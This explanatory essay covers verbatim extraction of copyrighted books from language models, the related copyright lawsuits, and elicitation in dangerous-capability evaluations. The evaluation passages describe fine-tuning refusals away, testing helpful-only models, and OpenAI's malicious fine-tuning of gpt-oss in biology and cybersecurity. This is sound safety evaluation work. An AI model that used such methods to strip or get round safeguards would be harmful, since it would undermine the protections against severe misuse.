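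Coverage of 35% or 49% is well above this floor, so generic phrases can't explain most of it. This is a good answer to one version of Cooper's objection, that the same short phrases appear in many texts.

The floor also shows that the comparison with GPT-4o before fine-tuning is misleading. A fine-tuned model writing about the wrong book covers 11.10% of a novel on average, whereas the original GPT-4o writing about the right book covers 7.36%. Some of the increase after fine-tuning therefore probably comes from a change in style, because a model that writes plain narrative prose will share more phrases with novels than one that writes like a chatbot.

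But 11.10% is probably too low an estimate of false positives, because the outputs in this comparison describe a different story, with different characters, places and events. An output based on the right summary will share more phrases with the book even if the model has never seen the book. Subtracting 11.10 from the 37 points that come from short matches leaves about 26 points, which could come from memorization, the summaries or both.

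The researchers offer two other arguments that coverage reflects memorization. First, books with high coverage for one model tend to have high coverage for the other two, with correlations of at least 0.90, and the three models also tend to match the same words within a book. Second, coverage is higher for popular books, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between average coverage and the number of ratings on the book site Goodreads. Popular books have more copies and quotations online, so we would expect models to memorize them better.

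Both results are consistent with memorization, but neither rules out other explanations. All three models received the same summaries, so wording leaked from a summary would produce matches in the same places, as would predictable sentences. Popular books may also be easier to predict. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered 13.4% of Colleen Hoover's *It Ends with Us* and 12.0% of *Fifty Shades of Grey*, compared with an average of 7.36%. Its longest matches in the two books were only 15 and 25 words.

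### Do the summaries give away the wording?

Cooper also objects to the prompts. The researchers made the summaries from the excerpts, so a summary may contain many of the words the model needs to reproduce. Their trimming step removes only matches that share at least five consecutive words with the prompt.

Suppose a novel contains the sentence "That evening she and her brother walked down to the harbour", and the summary says that a woman decides to walk to the harbour with her brother. If the model writes "her brother walked down to the harbour", it matches seven words of the novel. The trimming step removes nothing, because no five-word stretch of the match appears in the summary. But a model could easily write this without having seen the novel.

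The summaries contain a lot of information, including on average 57% of the proper nouns in an excerpt and about 20% of its other significant words. According to Cooper, the released code also includes an instruction for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order. Cooper didn't find this instruction in the code for the other two models, which makes the results harder to compare.

If the long passages came from the summaries, summaries that more closely resembled their excerpts should produce longer matches. The researchers tested for this leakage by measuring resemblance in four ways and checking whether closer summaries led to more extraction. Every correlation was between −0.04 and 0.09.

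This is useful evidence about long matches but weak evidence about total coverage. For each excerpt, the researchers correlated the summary's resemblance with the longest match in any of the 100 outputs. A summary could help the model produce dozens of five-word matches without changing the longest one. All the summaries also came from the same instruction and revealed fairly similar amounts. If every summary raised coverage by about the same amount, the correlation would be near zero even if that amount was large.

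Matches from the wrong part of the book are better evidence against leakage. When given a summary of one paragraph, the models sometimes reproduced text from another. Such cases made up 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 14.3% of DeepSeek V3.1's. A summary of one paragraph is unlikely to supply 20 consecutive words of a different one, although a repeated refrain or quotation in the book could produce a few such matches.

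Leakage isn't a plausible explanation for the longest matches. A 400-word passage is about 540 tokens. Even if the summary and the model's ability to imitate made each token 90% likely, the chance of getting all of them right would be less than one in 10²⁴ per attempt. Cooper accepts this point and writes that prompt leakage could not practically explain a match of 200 words.

The researchers measure the longest match in a single output without removing text that also appears in the prompt. A summary that quotes its excerpt could therefore inflate a match of 20 or 30 words. It can't account for a match of several hundred words, since the summary would have to contain most of the passage word for word.

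### Fine-tuning on synthetic stories

To find out what makes fine-tuning work, the researchers repeated the experiment with two other sets of training data. One was public-domain novels by Virginia Woolf, and the other was 5,736 machine-generated stories from SimpleStories, a dataset written in simple language. They tested both on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's for bringing out memorized text, but the synthetic stories worked much less well. The table combines the paper's results for Murakami with the figures Cooper gives for the synthetic stories.

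| Model | Coverage after synthetic stories | Longest match in one output | Coverage after Murakami | Longest match in one output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 18 words | 72.3% | 425 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 64 words | 70.8% | 326 words |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.3% | 90 words | 50.6% | 244 words |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning works by exposing the model again to text from its pre-training. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the pre-training data, while the synthetic stories were not. They cite related findings, including Kotha and Liang's 2026 finding that mixing pre-training data into fine-tuning restores knowledge the model acquired earlier.

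Cooper objects that this experiment changes the fine-tuning data, when the question is whether the tested book was in the original training data. The experiment also doesn't rule out that fine-tuning on real novels may make a model better at turning a detailed summary into novelistic prose, which would raise the number of short matches. This is a serious possibility because the synthetic stories use simple language, and a model trained to write simple sentences will write fewer that resemble Atwood's.

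Cooper also points out that the researchers had described extraction after synthetic fine-tuning as "near-zero", although GPT-4o's coverage was 19.4%. If 19.4% is near zero in this experiment, a similar figure elsewhere can't mean that a model memorized a fifth of a book. The abstract of the paper's September version instead says only that synthetic text leads to much less extraction.

I would not count all of the 19.4% as false positives, though, because *The Handmaid's Tale* was very probably in the training data and the model may have memorized some of it. The matches of 64 and 90 words from the other two models suggest that even fine-tuning on synthetic stories can bring out some memorized text. They also contradict the paper's statement that it produces virtually no long matches.

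For GPT-4o, the difference between a longest match of 18 words and one of 425 is much more informative than the difference in coverage, because better literary style can't explain a match of 425 words. The model must have memorized that passage before the fine-tuning, since Murakami's novels don't contain it. Fine-tuning on Murakami may have revealed memorized text because his books were in the pre-training data or because they are novels, but both explanations imply that the model had already memorized the text.

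### Where did the model find the text?

A long match, like any verbatim completion, doesn't show which copy of a passage the model learned from. Popular passages also appear in reviews, on quotation sites and in pirated copies on the web.

The researchers searched for the 50 longest matches from each book in two collections of web text, each with around four trillion tokens. About 90% of these matches were missing from both collections when the search required identical text. When the search ignored capitalisation and punctuation, the researchers found most of the matches, and only about 13% of those over 150 words were still missing.

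The exact search therefore greatly overstates how much of the text was absent from the web. The remaining 13% is some evidence that the models trained on complete books, and 80 of the 81 books are in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis. But the models might have seen text that isn't in the two web collections, and finding a book in a pirated collection doesn't show that a particular developer used it.

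### What the extraction costs

Cooper's last objection is that the researchers don't report the cost of their experiments, which matters for any claim about what ordinary users could do. Cooper had raised this with them before they released the paper. Cooper estimates from OpenAI's prices that generating the outputs cost at least $11,500 to $14,400 for GPT-4o alone, while the fine-tuning cost about $300.

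That comes to roughly $140 to $180 per book. It would pay for 100 attempts at every excerpt, with the matching words scattered among text that isn't in the book. The user would also need a copy of the book to write the summaries, find the matches and put them in order.

This is a strong objection to the paper's suggestion that people could use the method "with little effort" instead of buying a book. It doesn't affect the evidence that the models memorized long passages, because an expensive experiment can still show what the weights contain. The estimate also covers the whole measurement. Someone who wanted only one passage could use far fewer attempts, although they would still need a good description of it.

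Courts may care about both questions, and a later section discusses how the choice of method affects copyright disputes.

### The control that is still missing

The researchers have revised the paper several times since releasing it on 24 March 2026. The version of 9 September already includes the estimate of chance matches and the test of whether closer summaries lead to more extraction. The current version doesn't cite Cooper's critique, so these additions may not be a response to it. Neither side seems to have published a direct reply to the other's latest evidence.

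The claim about long passages holds despite all of Cooper's objections. Fine-tuning on unrelated novels made commercial models reproduce hundreds of consecutive words from books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and nobody has offered a plausible explanation other than memorization. When most of the matches are only a few words long, they don't establish that a model memorized 50% or 85% of a book. Those percentages could still be roughly right for some books. *The Hunger Games*, for example, has hundreds of matches longer than 20 words, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized more than half of it by a stricter test.

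The most useful control, which Cooper asks for, would be to run the same procedure on books published after each model's training data ended. It would use the same method of writing summaries, the same fine-tuned models, 100 sampled outputs per excerpt and the same count of five-word matches. Coverage of these books would come from generic phrases, leaked wording and good imitation, but not from memorization.

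If unseen novels had about 15% coverage, most of the reported coverage would be real memorization. If they had 35%, the average for the same-author books would come almost entirely from the method, though the books with the highest coverage would still stand out. The unseen novels would have to resemble the tested books for this comparison to be valid.

The same experiment could also produce a better minimum length than five words. A researcher could take the longest match for each excerpt and apply the conformal test that Cooper and colleagues propose, with the unseen books as controls. The test might show that a 15-word match is enough in this setting, or that even 30 words is too few.

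Finding suitable books shouldn't be difficult. Dan Brown and Suzanne Collins, who are among the tested authors, each published a novel in 2025 that has already been used as a control for Llama. The researchers would need to remove quotations from older works and check that the novels are newer than each model's training data. By Cooper's estimate, testing ten such books on GPT-4o would cost less than $2,000.

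## What the choice of method changes in copyright disputes

Showing that a model has memorized a book doesn't settle whether anyone infringed its copyright. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Most challenge training on protected works, and a growing number concern outputs that resemble a work. Extraction results can be evidence in these cases, but they bear on three separate legal questions, and an extraction method that suits one may be useless for another.

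| Legal question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Does the model itself contain a copy of the work? | The strongest available extraction from the weights, with a negative control and a record of how much of the work the prompts supplied |
| Do the outputs infringe? | Text that the product gave its users, compared with the parts of the work that copyright protects |
| Could the outputs replace the original in the market? | How long a readable stretch an ordinary user can get, how often and at what price; for indirect competition, evidence about sales |

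A developer also copies works when it downloads them and assembles a training dataset. Those copies exist whether or not the model memorizes anything, and a copyright holder can prove them from the developer's records without prompting the model.

### What the experts got out of Llama

The best-documented use of extraction evidence is in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Meta didn't dispute copying the books but relied on fair use, a defence in US law that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim.

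Meta's expert tested Llama with "adversarial prompting", a method meant to make models reproduce training text, and couldn't get more than 50 tokens of the authors' books out of any model. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests on the Llama model most prone to reproducing text. She also testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Judge Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read them.

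Chhabria first describes this limit as 50 words and punctuation marks (tokens), and later calls it "50 words". If the experts counted the model's own tokens, the limit was closer to 37 words.

Fifty tokens is also the standard suffix length in extraction research. If the experts used the standard test, they could not have detected a longer match, so the limit may come from the test and not from Llama. We can't tell, because Chhabria leaves out how the experts chose passages, how much of each book they put in the prompt, how many attempts they allowed and whether they tested chat models. The 60% is just as hard to interpret. It is so far above the usual rates for random passages that the authors' expert probably picked passages Llama was likely to reproduce or allowed many attempts.

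Summaries of copyright disputes can easily omit details of extraction tests. In its summary of *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, the US Copyright Office writes that Llama did not regurgitate any works, only certain "styles" of text. This is defensible if a "work" means a whole book, but it leaves out that an expert had extracted 50 tokens in most of her tests.

### Why another test of Llama recovered a whole book

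The finding in *Kadrey* seems to conflict with the near-exact copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that Cooper and colleagues extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, but the two tests may have differed in the book, the model, the prompts and the decoding rule.

The choice of book explains most of the gap. Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter* from one model, but J.K. Rowling was not a plaintiff. Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* was among the books in the lawsuit, and they could extract almost none of it from the same model, which agrees with the experts' results.

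The model matters too, since Llama 1 65B reproduced far less of *Harry Potter*. Meta had also post-trained its models not to output certain copyrighted text, and Chhabria thought this had worked. But post-training can suppress text without removing it from the weights, as it seems to have done with Llama 3.1 405B in the fine-tuning study discussed earlier. If the experts in *Kadrey* tested chat models, their results are weak evidence of what the weights contain.

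Longer prompts might have recovered more from the authors' books, as they did for *Beloved*. But prompt length can't explain the *Harry Potter* result, because that run started from a few words, and prompts of various lengths recovered nothing similar from *Sandman Slim*.

The decoding rule makes little difference to a single passage of *Harry Potter*. Lemley and Cooper report 50-token passages throughout the book with extraction probabilities above 95%. If a whole passage has a probability of 95%, each token in it must have at least that probability, so greedy decoding always produces the passage and sampling nearly always does. The rule matters more for the whole book, which is roughly 2,000 50-token passages long. If each passage had a 95% chance, sampling would get all of them right less than once in 10⁴⁴ runs. Cooper and colleagues instead used beam search, which has no randomness.

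Chhabria's finding is probably right about *Sandman Slim*, but it can't be applied to other books. He wrote that if Llama could generate significant portions of the authors' books, it would threaten the market for them. An author whose book Llama 3.1 70B reproduces from its opening line would have had a much stronger argument.

### Which outputs could replace a book?

US courts weigh four factors in deciding fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Chhabria treats the last as the most important. He describes three ways training might harm an author's market, and extraction evidence is relevant to only one of them.

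The first is that people read the model's output instead of buying the book. Chhabria compares Llama with the searchable database in the *Google Books* case, where users could see snippets adding up to as much as 16% of a book. An appeals court found no significant harm, partly because the snippets were scattered. It added that a coherent block of the same size would raise "a very different question". A short passage can also matter if it is the heart of the work.

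Coverage is a poor measure of substitution because it counts scattered fragments the same as continuous text. By the reasoning in *Google Books*, the 406 consecutive words of *Slouching Towards Bethlehem* extracted in the fine-tuning study should worry a rights holder more than the short matches from *The Client*, even though *The Client* had higher coverage.

The price of extraction also matters. Ahmed and colleagues' copy of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $120, too much to compete with a paperback. Their less complete copy from Gemini 2.5 Pro cost under $3, not counting the search for settings that worked.

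A second possible harm is the loss of fees for licensing books as training data. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular because every fair use case involves a fee that the defendant didn't pay, so no extraction result could have changed his conclusion.

The third is market dilution, in which people use a model to produce large numbers of competing books that don't copy the originals. Chhabria found this argument far more promising, but the authors had presented almost no evidence for it. An AI-generated romance can take sales from another without sharing a sentence with it, so the relevant evidence would be sales figures.

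Judges and scholars disagree about whether US law recognises this harm. Two days before the *Kadrey* ruling, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use. He compared the competing works that might result to those of schoolchildren who learn to write well. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because one person with a language model can produce far more than a pupil can. The Copyright Office supported the dilution theory in its 2025 report on generative AI training, but Lemley and Cooper argue that existing cases flatly reject it. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where the competition was more direct, another US court rejected the fair use defence of a company that had trained a legal research tool on Reuters' case summaries, mainly because the tool was a market substitute.

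Evidence of extraction and claims of market dilution are also likely to help different authors. Models tend to memorize famous books, while Chhabria expects dilution to hurt lesser-known writers most. An obscure novelist may therefore have a good dilution claim even if the extraction rate for their books is near zero.

### Does the model contain a copy?

*Kadrey* and *Bartz* were about the copies that Meta and Anthropic made for training. Lemley and Cooper say that no US court has yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy of a work it memorized.

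In an earlier *Kadrey* ruling, which Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v Meta* summarises, Chhabria dismissed as nonsensical the broader claim that the Llama models are "derivative works" (adaptations) of the authors' books. That claim would have covered every book in the training data, memorized or not. The ruling leaves open how a court would treat a particular book that a model outputs nearly word for word.

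In November 2025, a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that the model behind ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The decision is under appeal. In the same month, a London court reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator, holding in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

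The two decisions don't directly contradict each other, because the courts applied different laws to different kinds of model and heard different evidence. The extraction methods also differed. According to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026), Getty got its trademark to appear in generated images by imitating the exact grammar and structure of its captions. Because the trademark appears on thousands of photographs, generating it is weak evidence that the weights encode any one of them. Output containing the full lyrics of a particular song is much stronger evidence that the weights encode that song, provided the product didn't fetch the lyrics from the web.

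In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office takes a position close to the Munich court's. It argues that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cites no case for this. The Office also leaves open the difficult question of when a model "contains" a text.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, argues that the potential to reproduce a work doesn't show that the model stores it. The post cites Morris and colleagues' estimate that models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters, which is a tiny fraction of the training data. The calculation shows that a model can't store everything it trained on, and Lemley and Cooper agree. But a 100,000-word novel takes up about 0.6 megabytes as plain text, so 450 megabytes would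 hold about 750 of them. A court therefore can't determine from total capacity alone whether a model stores a particular novel.

### Lemley and Cooper's prediction

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They start from the Copyright Act, which defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", stably enough for people to perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate it. The definition of "fixed", read literally, covers only copies the author authorised, which would mean nobody could make an infringing copy. Since the wording is incoherent, they think courts will have to rely on purpose and analogy.

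They sort works into three groups:

- **Works that come out reliably.** Llama 3.1 70B reproduces *Harry Potter* from a short prompt every time. A court would probably treat this much like a computer file and find a copy.
- **Works that don't come out.** Thousands of attempts on a book like *Sandman Slim* produce nothing close to the text, so there is no copy in any meaningful legal sense, at least as far as current methods can tell.
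- **Works that come out occasionally.** If it takes a thousand attempts to get the text, Lemley and Cooper think there is probably no copy.

They argue that, in the third group, the model clearly doesn't store the 999 other outputs but generates them on the fly. If the model doesn't contain those, it seems odd to say that it contains the one output that happens to match a book. They compare the model with Microsoft Word, which can produce any novel but doesn't contain them all.

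Lemley and Cooper acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with Word. A memorized passage might have a probability of one in a thousand, while each of the other outputs has a probability of one in a hundred million. That would set the passage apart from anything in Word, which doesn't make any sentence more likely than another.

The decoding rule can also change which group a passage falls into. A passage with a probability of 0.1% takes about a thousand samples on average to extract, which puts it in the third group. But if every other continuation is less probable, a deterministic method such as beam search will often find the passage in one run, which puts it in the first group. Under a functional test, whether a company is distributing an infringing copy could therefore depend on which decoding method an expert witness used, even though the weights are identical.

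The answer could also change after the model's release. If researchers invent a better extraction method, a work that seemed absent may become easy to extract, even though the model hasn't changed. "Straightforward" also has no agreed threshold, so a court would have to decide whether, say, a few hundred jailbreak attempts are too many. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a court would also have to decide whether text recovered that way was straightforward to extract from the original model.

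If a model is an infringing copy, so is every duplicate of it, even one that nobody ever prompts for the book. Developers who publish their weights would be more exposed to liability than those who keep them on their own servers, and courts could in principle order the destruction of models. Fair use might still protect the developer. A court might also dismiss a copy as trivial if nobody can practically extract it, though no court has yet done so in such a case.

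Lemley and Cooper call their conclusion unsatisfying. They would prefer a rule that excludes copies nobody ever perceives and depends only on whether the model generates infringing output. They doubt that current law allows this and worry that Congress would make things worse if it reopened the Copyright Act. Lemley discloses that he has represented the defendants in *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, although he had no clients as of July 2026.

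### The case for separating memorization from copyright

Haviv and colleagues argue that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. It isn't sufficient because copyright protects only original expression, and a model may memorize facts, stock phrases or legal notices without copying anything an author owns. Copyright in a news article that mostly conveys facts may cover only near-identical wording.

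Copyright in a novel covers its developed characters and plot as well as its exact text, so infringement does not require memorization of exact text. A court could find that GPT-4.1's close imitation of *A Game of Thrones* infringes, even though the model scored zero for near-verbatim recall.

Their more contentious claim is that successful extraction doesn't show that the model holds a copy. Standard software displays the same text every time it opens a PDF, whereas extraction, they argue, is unreliable and depends on what the researcher already knows. Cooper and colleagues, for example, prompted Llama with passages from *The Great Gatsby* to get more of the book. They compare a model to an encrypted file that nobody has the key to. Such a file contains all the information in the original but arguably isn't a copy of it. They also point to experiments that reconstruct images from brain scans.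 The scans contain information about what a person saw, but a separate system, trained on many other images, fills in much of the picture.

Lemley and Cooper reply that the brain-scan analogy gets the causation wrong. A prompt affects whether memorized text becomes visible, but training put the text there. An extraction test also has no second system to fill in gaps, because the model under test writes the text itself. This reply is convincing when the test has a good negative control. If prompts of the same kind extract nothing from novels outside the training data, the prompts can't be supplying the missing text.

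The encrypted file is a better analogy, but it supports a narrower conclusion. For *Harry Potter*, the "key" is a few opening words that anyone can look up, but for a passage that appears only after an 800-token prefix, it is several pages of the book, and someone who has those pages probably has the rest. Haviv and colleagues are right that the amount of text in the prompt matters, and a functional test like the one Lemley and Cooper predict could account for it.

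The remaining disagreement is mostly legal. Lemley and Cooper sympathise with the proposal as policy but doubt that it describes US law. Courts have enforced copyright in unpublished letters, for example, and have generally rejected the theory that a copy must communicate something to someone. Lemley and Cooper also dispute that models mostly memorize generic or weakly protected material, since researchers have extracted many creative works.

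### Outputs in ordinary use

A court can rule on a claim about outputs without deciding what the weights contain. In *New York Times v. Microsoft*, where OpenAI is also a defendant, a court declined in 2025 to dismiss the newspaper's claim that outputs were substantially similar to its articles. The parties have argued over whether the newspaper's prompts were an abnormal use of the product.

The objection that the prompts were unusual is weak against a claim that the model contains the articles, since unusual prompts can reveal what the weights encode. It is stronger against a claim that the model's output replaces the articles, because readers won't cancel their subscriptions over text that only a specialist can obtain. The objection may also affect who is responsible for the output. Haviv and colleagues stress that the user chooses the prompt and starts the generation.

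Finding out how often ordinary users receive protected text would require measuring ordinary use, which Lemley and Cooper note researchers have rarely studied. The closest evidence comes from Aerni and colleagues, who found matches of at least 1,000 characters in about 0.01% of answers. At that rate, a billion answers would include about 100,000 such matches, though some would be of text that nobody owns.

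An output can also copy an article that the model never memorized. In case C-250/25, the first on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court, the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot, which can search the web and use the articles it finds. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the Advocate General advised the court on 3 November to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, though he discussed them at length and reserved the right to revise his views. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) states that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

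Szpunar thinks that retrieving and reusing articles in chatbot answers can infringe press publishers' rights in some circumstances. Rijo (2026) describes two in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*: answers that let readers skip the article, and scraping past a paywall. The facts in an article are still free to use. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who had not ruled when EconoTimes published *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026).

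Web search is a source of error in an extraction test, because a chatbot that finds an article online can quote it without having memorized it. But where the text came from may not matter to a legal claim that the chatbot's output infringes copyright.

### From "extracted" to "infringes"

Someone who argues that a developer infringed copyright because a researcher extracted a passage needs several further steps.

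| Step | Technical or legal |
|---|---|
| The output matches the work closely | Technical, with a tolerance that the researcher chooses |
| The text came from the weights and not from the prompt, a web search or a good guess | Technical |
| What the weights encode is a "copy" | Legal, but dependent on evidence about how hard extraction is |
| The matching text is protected and more than trivial | Legal |
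| The developer is responsible for the copying | Legal |
| No exception such as fair use applies | Legal, with evidence about purpose and market |

A large extraction effort, such as 10,000 attempts, can be good evidence of memorization but poor evidence of infringement. It mainly strengthens the second step, if the researcher also runs the controls. It may weaken the third, because text that takes great effort to extract is less likely to count as a copy under the functional test. It also does little to support a claim of direct substitution.

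Failure to extract a book from a model does not show that the developer never copied it for training. Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' books, regardless of how much of them Llama can reproduce. Failed extraction is also unreliable evidence that the model's weights contain no copy, because a different prompt or decoding rule might have extracted the text.

In court, though, a failure to extract text can matter more than it does in science. Under a functional test, text that nobody can readily extract isn't a copy, even if the weights encode it. Although Meta had the burden of proving fair use, the argument that Llama's outputs could replace the authors' books failed because neither side's expert had extracted more than 50 tokens of any of their books. A plaintiff whose expert uses a weak extraction procedure may therefore lose an argument that a stronger procedure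 would have supported.

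## Elicitation in dangerous-capability evaluations

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They compare the results with capability thresholds to help decide which safeguards the model needs and who may use it. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model has reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. Anthropic released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to two earlier models.

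As with extraction, failure on a dangerous-capability test is weaker evidence than success. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, lacked a necessary tool or had too few attempts. For example, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, scored zero on a written test about biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the human expert baseline of about 20%.

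The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation got from a model and what a stronger method would get. Testers can only measure it against the strongest method they have tried, so the true gap may be larger. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can score 60% on some test, and its model scores 45%. That result supports a release only if there is good reason to think the remaining gap is under 15 points.

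### Levels of elicitation

Each kind of elicitation imitates a different kind of user.

| Level | What the tester does | Who could do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Asks once, in ordinary words | A casual user |
| Better prompts | Rewords the task, adds worked examples or allows longer reasoning | A practised user |
| Repeated attempts | Runs the task many times and keeps any success | A persistent user who can recognise a success |
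| Tools and scaffolding | Connects the model to a browser, a terminal or other software | A programmer who builds agents |
| No refusal training | Tests a version trained to comply, often called "helpful-only" | Someone who gets past the refusals, or removes them from downloaded weights |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further in the hazardous field | A skilled and well-funded group that has the weights |

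Testers can combine these levels, and a higher one doesn't always produce a higher score. A fine-tuned model without a browser may do worse on a research task than an ordinary model with one.

Developers cannot try every adversarial prompt, but they can roughly estimate what a successful jailbreak would obtain by testing the helpful-only version, which rarely refuses. This test also distinguishes refusal from inability. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself, the released model refused. The helpful-only version complied but fell well short of the necessary capability. Without this second test, the safety argument would have depended entirely on the released model continuing to refuse.

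How far up the table a developer should test depends partly on how it releases the model. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can restrict fine-tuning, although someone might steal the weights. If it publishes them, anyone with enough skill and money can use every method in the table, and the developer can't take the model back.

### How much repeated attempts add

Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks in an evaluation when it gets one attempt at each. If every task is equally hard and the attempts are independent, it should solve about 67% of them (1 − 0.8⁵) when it gets five attempts at each.

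But the formula can be badly wrong for an average over many tasks, as it was for passages of text. If the model has a 40% chance per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, then in five attempts it will solve about 92% (1 − 0.6⁵) of the first half and none of the second, for an overall rate of 46%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
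| 20% on every task | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 40% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 20% | 46% | 50% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If a model's average success rate is 20% with one attempt per task, its success rate with five attempts can be anywhere from 20% to 67%. The rate is highest when all tasks are equally difficult for the model, because extra attempts add little on tasks it already solves most of the time. To find out where a model falls in this range, a tester has to run each task several times and look at the results task by task.

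Wallace and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need on professional-level security challenges. They fitted a curve to the success rates they had measured:

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success per attempt and α describes how much retries help. If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. If α is smaller, later attempts mostly repeat earlier failures. With p = 20%, for example, solving 75% of the tasks takes seven attempts if α is 1 and 39 if α is 0.5.

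In one study, researchers estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the challenges. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the model will eventually solve every challenge, because the curve always approaches 100%. The data may not support this. If half the challenges are beyond the model, as in the second row of the table, its solve rate will never reach 75%, however many attempts it gets.

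Extra attempts also help less when nobody can tell which one succeeded. In a security challenge, the model has to find a hidden string, so a program can check each attempt. Multiple-choice biology questions have no such check, so Wallace and colleagues tried taking the most common answer from several runs, but this didn't improve the scores. Voting only helps on questions where the correct answer is already the most common one. If the model usually makes the same mistake, adding runs makes the vote more likely to select that wrong answer.

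### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger of its two versions as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning. Developers of open-weight models had often estimated the potential for harm from the released version's refusal rate on unsafe requests, which Wallace and colleagues thought was inadequate because an attacker can train the refusals away.

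They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which rewards a model for successful outputs. The work had three parts:

1. They trained a version that almost never refused, while keeping its general abilities intact.
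2. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public, internal and machine-generated biology data.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice challenges with a terminal and a browser. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the ordinary version for cybersecurity, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. In biology, they also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

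The biology training raised several scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for this task.

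Fine-tuning helped much less with cybersecurity. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The evaluation also included five simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a series of steps. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. This suggests that all the models lack important skills, but it can't show whether fine-tuning brought gpt-oss any closer to success.

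### Why the gains differed between fields

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and neither helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused the security tasks. The fine-tuned version didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. Its failures were mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so a little more training on security tasks was unlikely to fix these failures.

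The researchers also tried to raise the security scores by training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions, and by building scaffolding in which the model proposed several next steps and picked the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points. More elaborate scaffolding might have helped, since the paper cites earlier work in which systems that track progress and delegate to subagents performed better.

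For the same model, stronger elicitation raised the score on one biology test from zero to above the expert baseline but left the security scores almost unchanged. A developer therefore can't allow for stronger elicitation by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

### The decision to release it

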